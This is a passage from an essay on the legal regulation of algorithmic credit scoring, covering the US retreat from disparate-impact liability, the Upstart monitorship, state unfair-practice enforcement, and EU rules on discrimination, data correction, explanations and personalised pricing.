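Lenders have relied on this kind of comparison before. Kumar and colleagues found that by 2022 no one had successfully challenged traditional credit scores under disparate impact. One reason they give is that lenders could credibly say the scores expanded credit to minorities compared with other methods. A search for less discriminatory alternatives corrects the benchmark by comparing a model with the best one the lender could reasonably use, rather than with an older, cruder one.

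When the CFPB renewed Upstart's letter in 2020, it required the company to document its model, monitor its performance over time, test variables and groups of variables for disparate impact, check predictive accuracy for each demographic group and research fairer alternatives. Langenbucher sees these conditions as a step beyond discrimination law and a possible cornerstone of financial regulation. But the duty to research alternatives comes from the last step of a disparate-impact case. The CFPB applied that step to the design of the model instead of waiting for a lawsuit, so her proposal and the repair of discrimination law overlap here more than her title suggests.

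In June 2022, the CFPB ended the letter at the request of Upstart, which wanted to change its model without waiting for the agency's review. By then, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax was examining the model as a separate monitor, under a 2020 agreement between Upstart, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund.

The monitor found that Black applicants were less likely to be approved, by a margin large enough to matter in practice. Its third report, in 2022, identified a potentially viable alternative model with a smaller gap. Its final report, in March 2024, recorded an impasse over how much predictive accuracy a lender must be willing to lose. The monitor found a possible remedy without identifying a variable responsible for the gap, which counts against Langenbucher's view that the law needs a distinct building block. But the monitor worked with Upstart's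 cooperation and could not make the company adopt the alternative.

### The US retreat from disparate impact

US agencies have since abandoned disparate-impact liability, the doctrine under which a court might have settled how much accuracy a lender must give up. In April 2025, President Trump issued an executive order denouncing the doctrine as a threat to "meritocracy". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed it from its guidance, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

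The CFPB proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from Regulation B. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The final rule, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July 2026. For the first time in nearly 50 years, Regulation B treats disparate impact as outside the ECOA.

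The CFPB bases its reasoning on the statute's text, concluding that the words "on the basis of" do not refer to the effects of an action, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Langenbucher had noted a similar gap in the ECOA's wording, but the rule does not confirm her argument about technology, because the CFPB's reading would also protect a lender whose model had only ten variables.

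The practical effect is large for opaque models. The CFPB had already told Congress in spring 2026 that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A lender who lets the model choose its variables seldom leaves such evidence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces the ECOA, has stopped bringing disparate-impact claims as well, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

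Borrowers can still sue, and courts may reject the CFPB's reading of the ECOA. Federal courts had accepted disparate-impact claims under the act since the 1980s, and a 2024 Supreme Court ruling means they no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. But courts that accepted these claims often relied on the old regulation, and lenders can now argue that they followed the new one in good faith, which is a defence under the ECOA. For home loans, the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling still allows disparate-impact claims under the FHA.

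Opponents have challenged the rule in two federal courts. A suit in the District of Columbia was pending when the National Consumer Law Center published *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed another in Massachusetts, which their lawyers announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). These plaintiffs also challenge the rule's restrictions on credit programmes meant to help disadvantaged groups and its narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying.

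### Unfair practices and the states

In *Algorithmic UDAP*, Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) examine the laws against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices as a different legal basis. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. They turned this test and the disparate impact test into measurable criteria and applied both to a simulated lender. They conclude that the two tests may give the same result for a particular model, but that unfairness is a separate standard, mainly because it weighs harms against benefits.

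Under disparate impact, Upstart's 27% more approvals would not excuse it if an equally good model had a smaller gap between groups. Under the unfairness test, the extra approvals would count as a benefit and the higher price for a Howard graduate as an injury, which she could hardly avoid if she did not know that her college affected the price. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that regulators have given little guidance on how to weigh such benefits against injuries.

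The ban on abusive practices forbids taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's lack of understanding. That might include charging more to people who compare fewer offers, a practice that disparate impact handles badly. However, state laws seldom contain this ban, and federal agencies have shown little interest in using consumer protection law against discrimination. In 2023, a federal court struck down the CFPB's attempt to add discrimination to its manual on unfair practices, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

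That leaves the states, all of which have laws against unfair or deceptive practices, although Gillis and colleagues note that seven exempt most lenders. Massachusetts used its law, together with the ECOA, against the student lender Earnest, which agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by scoring applicants partly on the average default rate at their college.

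That variable resembles the one at issue in the Upstart study, but here an enforcement agency could identify it and demand a change. Earnest also had to set up controls and testing for its models. The case settled, so no court ruled on the state's theory. The ECOA claims would also be harder to bring under the new Regulation B, but the state-law claims do not depend on it.

### Article 6 of the EU directive

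EU legislators have extended anti-discrimination law while US agencies have cut it back. Article 6 of Directive 2023/2225, the new Consumer Credit Directive, keeps the draft's ban on discrimination against consumers who legally reside in the EU. The ban covers nationality, place of residence and the grounds in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, but allows different conditions of access to credit if objective criteria duly justify them. Member states had to apply the directive's rules from 20 November 2026.

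The final article still does not say whether it covers indirect discrimination. The exception for objective criteria suggests that it does, since this kind of justification normally applies only to indirect discrimination. But the exception does not distinguish between direct and indirect discrimination, so a lender might cite default statistics to defend openly using a protected characteristic, much as insurers cited life expectancy before the EU court's 2011 ruling. Article 6 also lacks the rule in earlier directives that shifts the burden of proof to the defendant.

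In her 2025 chapter, *The Surprising Impotence of Anti-Discrimination Law in the Age of AI*, Langenbucher draws on the problems she identified in 2023 to argue that the directive missed the chance to create a modern rule for algorithmic underwriting. The criticism is fair, because Article 6 gives rejected applicants a right but no workable way to prove a violation. That does not mean discrimination law could not have provided one. Legislators could have let courts treat a model as one practice when its elements cannot be separated, as Title VII does for employment, or required lenders to search for less discriminatory alternatives before using a model.

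## Her turn to financial regulation and what has come of it

In the last part of her paper, Langenbucher discusses control of models and data, correction of data, reasons for refusals and personalised pricing, drawing on existing US law and on EU drafts of the time. Much of what she proposes would take effect before any borrower sues, as would the alternative, a duty to search for fairer models.

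EU law now deals with all four in some form, but in separate laws. According to Langenbucher's lecture slides, *AI Credit Underwriting and Scoring*, the AI Act mostly regulates those who develop and use AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, and the Consumer Credit Directive contains the loan-specific rules on discrimination and explanation.

### Control of models and data

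The AI Act classes systems that assess creditworthiness or produce credit scores as high-risk, because they affect who gets access to money and may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. A developer must manage risks throughout the system's life, document the model, keep records, allow for human oversight, and test accuracy and security. The training data must suit the population on which lenders will use the model and be as free of errors and gaps as possible. The developer must also check for bias, and may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to do so, under strict safeguards. Many US lenders lack such data.

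Developers of scoring models check their own compliance before putting a model on the market. A bank's existing supervisor normally enforces the Act as well. Scoring agencies and many fintech platforms are not financial institutions, so they answer to other authorities. A bank and the agency that supplies its scores may therefore have different supervisors for the same model.

Langenbucher uses a case from medicine to show what an audit can find. An algorithm in US hospitals selected patients with complex needs for extra care by predicting what each would cost in a year. Researchers at Berkeley found that hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be much sicker to get the same score. If two equally sick patients cost $10,000 and $7,000 a year, an algorithm that predicts both costs exactly will still rank the second patient lower.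 An auditor who only compares predictions with actual costs will find nothing wrong. To find the problem, the auditor must ask whether cost was the right thing to predict and compare it with another measure of sickness.

A lending model can go wrong in the same way when it learns from defaults on overpriced loans. An auditor who knows the price of each past loan could notice this. One remedy Langenbucher mentions is to weight a variable differently for different groups, but this would be disparate treatment if race defines the groups.

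She also doubts that audits will find all historical bias. In the hospital case, an audit could question a single deliberate choice, the programmers' use of cost as the measure. When a model selects and weights thousands of variables itself, there may be no such choice. Her example is a former rule that a married woman could borrow only if her husband signed the contract. After a reform, the developer can adjust the model for the change, but many other variables still reveal which applicants are married women. The lender also has few records of women who borrowed alone, so a model fitted to them will be less precise until new loans supply enough data, even if an audit reveals the shortage.

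Even a successful audit may leave groups unequal. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025), which Langenbucher co-wrote, acknowledges that higher accuracy does not guarantee fair treatment. An audit of the invented lender might confirm that its data are sound and that the gap between women and men reflects differences in income. The AI Act does not settle whether the lender must still narrow that gap. It requires developers to look for bias that harms fundamental rights or leads to discrimination prohibited by EU law. The Act therefore relies partly on the same doctrine that Langenbucher considers unfit for these models, and quality control can supply evidence for that doctrine but cannot replace it.

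Lenders don't yet have to meet these duties. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation moved the date for credit scoring to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This change may help developers who start testing early.

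The Act will not apply to every model even in December 2027. A grace period covers systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. Some lenders may also dispute that a simple statistical scorecard counts as AI. In *Automated Credit Advice for Retail Customers*, Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ (2026) report considerable uncertainty in practice about which rules apply, and the debate over the legal definition of AI adds to it.

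The Act also gives borrowers no claim for damages. Langenbucher looked to the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have given claimants access to evidence and eased their burden of proof. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### Correcting the data

Data from websites, phones and social networks contain more mistakes than a traditional credit file, and the borrower is often the only person who can recognise them. In the US, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 lets people dispute entries in their credit reports. The consumer reporting agency, the company that compiled the report, must then investigate and delete or correct what it cannot verify. Langenbucher mistakenly writes that the FTC investigates. A lender that refuses a loan or charges more because of a report must tell the applicant, which gives her a reason to check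 her file when an error may have affected the decision.

The FCRA's weakness is that it applies only to consumer reporting agencies, and many companies that collect alternative data claim to be "conduits" that pass information on without evaluating it. If that claim succeeds, borrowers have no right under the Act to see or correct the data these companies hold. The CFPB proposed treating many data brokers as consumer reporting agencies in December 2024 but withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

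The GDPR has no such gap, because it applies to almost any company that processes personal data. People can ask what a company holds about them and have errors corrected or, in some cases, data erased. But companies usually tell people about the processing when they collect the data, in standard terms that few people read. If a company later lawfully passes the data to a lender, it need not tell them again. The lender must, but banks typically do so in their general terms and conditions. Langenbucher expects "rational apathy" because checking the records of dozens of companies takes time, most of which will be wasted.

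The new Consumer Credit Directive brings EU law closer to the American model. Under Article 19 of the final text published by the Council of the EU, consumers must be told within 30 days when a missed payment is entered in a credit database. If a lender refuses a loan because of such a database, it must tell the applicant the result of the search, which database it used and what categories of data it considered. Member states must also provide a complaints procedure. These rules are useful, but they cover credit databases, not the data a lender gathers from its own website or an applicant's phone.

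Some alternative data may be impossible to correct in any useful sense. A wrong address in a file can be replaced with the right one. But if the file records seven typing errors in a message, the count may be accurate and the lender's inference from it still wrong, because the applicant was typing on a moving bus. A right to replace false data with true data offers little help in such a case, and Langenbucher leaves open what correction would mean.

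### Reasons for a refusal

In the US, the ECOA and Regulation B also require a lender that refuses an application to state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. This adverse action notice is meant to expose discrimination as well as errors. The lender must name the factors that actually lowered the score, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if their connection with repayment is unclear. The 2026 changes to Regulation B left this duty in place.

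Langenbucher wondered how regulators would apply the duty to give reasons when lenders use opaque models. The CFPB had addressed this in May 2022, when it told lenders that they could not use a model too complex for them to give specific reasons. But a lender can satisfy the duty with a short list, since, according to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant.

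The GDPR doesn't require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by solely automated means. When Langenbucher wrote, the EU's Court of Justice had yet to decide whether this right covered credit scores. In case C-634/21, a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known scoring company. SCHUFA refused to disclose the details and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

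The Court rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower would have had no one to ask about the score, because the bank did not know how it worked and SCHUFA, which did, had not made the decision.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court settled more of what a scoring company must explain. A mobile phone provider had refused a customer a contract because of a poor score. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles behind her result. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might suffice, but handing over a complex formula would not. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs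 secrecy against her right to know.

Lenders can produce such explanations with software that examines a finished model from outside. Bauer and colleagues describe two widely used methods. SHAP takes the difference between an applicant's score and the average score and divides it among the variables. If the average is 650 and Alice scores 720, SHAP might attribute 30 of the extra 70 points to her income and 25 to her lack of late payments, with smaller gains and losses for other factors. The other method, DiCE, looks for small changes in an applicant's data that would have led to a different decision. Bob, who scores 640, might learn that he would have passed 700 if he had earned €60,000 instead of €40,000, or if he had used 30% of his available credit instead of 85%.

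Redundant encoding makes both kinds of answer less informative. Suppose twenty overlapping variables contain the same information about an applicant and together lower her score by 40 points. SHAP treats interchangeable variables alike, so it would assign two points to each. A single late payment that lowered her score by ten points would rank above all of them, and a notice with four reasons might mention none of the twenty. A German regional court in Bayreuth has ordered a credit bureau to state what a score would have been without each piece of data. In this example, removing any one of the twenty might not change the score, because the other nineteen would supply the same information. Grouping related variables would help, but someone has to decide which belong together.

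### An intermediary for explanations

At present the lender or scoring company chooses which explanation to give, and it has reasons to prefer some to others. A bank can tell Bob to earn more and leave out another explanation that would reveal unlawful discrimination. It can also change the explanation without changing the model. The explanation method SHAP measures Alice's score against a reference group, so the bank can choose a group that makes her sex appear to matter less.

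Judges and data protection authorities often lack the expertise to tell whether an explanation is adequate. In Austria, a data protection authority can inspect secret material in private, but in Germany, borrowers enforce their right of access in civil courts, where confidentiality orders don't keep the material from the opposing party. According to Bauer and colleagues, SCHUFA has responded by using only logistic regression and a method that combines many small decision trees. It gives consumers simplified explanations in an app and reserves the full details for data protection authorities.

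Bauer, Franke, Gill and Langenbucher propose a trusted intermediary that would hold the model, its training data and its documentation. An applicant would receive a report on her score, listing the factors that mattered and realistic changes that would have altered the result, with a warning that the explanation is an approximation. Supervisors would receive a report on the whole model, showing its most influential variables and its results for different groups. Neither applicants nor supervisors would need to see the source code.

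The intermediary could be a public agency or a business that lenders pay. In *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring*, Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026) favour accrediting intermediaries before they start work. An accredited firm would not be allowed to certify explanations of a model it had helped the same client design, and a firm that depended on a few large clients would face closer scrutiny.

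The legal obstacles are considerable. The lender would still have to answer GDPR requests, and if its answer differed from the intermediary's, the borrower could use the difference against the lender. An intermediary that merely followed the lender's instructions would not be independent, while one that shared control of the data would take on heavy duties. The GDPR also restricts the use of personal data for new purposes, so it is unclear when either may reuse past borrowers' records to explain a new applicant's score.

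The proposal would make it harder for lenders to pick convenient explanations. It would not make an individual report more informative when thousands of variables overlap, and most borrowers would probably never request one. The report to supervisors looks more valuable because it doesn't depend on borrowers acting and would show gaps between groups. That part of the proposal comes close to the test of results that Gillis recommends for discrimination law.

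### What lenders may use to judge creditworthiness

Explanations would be easier if lenders used fewer kinds of data, and Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive restricts which kinds they may use. A lender must base its assessment on relevant, accurate and verified information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. It may not use categories of data that the GDPR treats as especially sensitive, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among those categories, so protection against their use depends on Article 6 and national law.

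The directive also bans the use of social networks as a source of data. The European Parliament's draft had applied this ban only to lenders and crowdfunding providers, and Langenbucher pointed out that credit intermediaries could escape it. The final Article 19 forbids both lenders and intermediaries from processing social network data found in credit databases.

She concedes that redundant encoding limits what such bans can achieve, so the problem she identified in discrimination law also affects her own remedy. Article 18 avoids part of this problem by stating which data lenders may use, not only which they may not. If lenders follow it strictly, they will have fewer substitutes for the banned data. But a record of someone's expenses can still show where they shop, whether they have children and what time of day they spend money.

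Under a strict reading, lenders might also have to give up some of the data that reveal invisible primes, because the phone type and e-mail provider that the German furniture shop used are not obviously financial or economic circumstances. The directive might not cover the shop itself, since it exempts certain interest-free credit that sellers provide without a third party. Large online sellers qualify for the exemption if customers must pay within 14 days and late-payment charges are limited.

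The directive also focuses more on loans that people cannot repay than on mistaken refusals. Lenders must assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest, to prevent over-indebtedness, and may lend only if the consumer is likely to repay. These rules address real abuses, particularly in payday lending, but a lender that wrongly refuses a good borrower breaks none of them, and this is the mistake Langenbucher expects the market to correct least. Article 18 does help people with little credit history slightly, by forbidding lenders to rely on credit history alone. Open terms such as "the interest of the consumer" also leave member states considerable room to interpret the assessment differently.

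Borrowers gain stronger rights when a lender uses automated processing. They can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, give their own view, and ask the lender to review its decision. They have these rights even if a loan officer makes the final decision, whereas whether the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply can depend on how strongly the officer relied on the score. When refusing a loan, the lender must tell the applicant that it used automated processing and that she has a right to human assessment. The AI Act adds a more general right to an explanation of decisions made with high-risk systems, which matters mainly where other EU law doesn't already provide one.

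The Parliament's draft would have required lenders to disclose the categories of data they used and the weight of each. Langenbucher doubted that this was compatible with black-box models. The final text is weaker in this respect, because it dropped the requirement to disclose weights. A borrower may therefore get an explanation that is clear but too general to challenge. Human review has a similar limit, because an employee who sees only the model's score may have no better basis for a decision than the model had.

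Member states had to adopt national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). Germany was still working from a government draft three weeks before the first deadline, as Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ show. Because a directive does not by itself bind private lenders, a borrower whose country has not passed the necessary law cannot simply invoke Article 18 against her bank.

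### Personalised pricing

All these rules assume that the model is built to predict default. A lender can also train a model to predict who will accept an expensive loan, perhaps because they are in a hurry or do not compare offers. Suppose two people with the same default risk each want to borrow €10,000 for three years. The model predicts that only the first will shop around, so the lender offers the first 8% interest and the second 11%. The second borrower pays about €500 more in total, although the lender has judged her risk correctly.

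Langenbucher raises this problem but leaves it for legislators to solve. Discrimination law helps if such a lender targets a protected group, a practice that US authorities call reverse redlining. It often fails to protect students, recent immigrants or refugees unless, for example, the lender's customers are also disproportionately of one sex or ethnic origin. Correcting data would not help the borrower in the example either, because the lender's information about her is accurate.

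The Commission's draft of the directive encouraged lenders to tailor prices to a consumer's purchasing power. Article 13 of the final version requires them to tell consumers when a personalised offer results from automated processing of personal data. It doesn't require them to say that someone with the same risk would pay less, which Langenbucher considers the key information because it might prompt a borrower to look elsewhere. The directive also requires member states to prevent excessively high interest rates, for example with caps, but lets them decide what is excessive. An 11% loan would probably fall below most caps, and the borrower in the example would learn that her offer was personalised but not that she was paying €500 extra.
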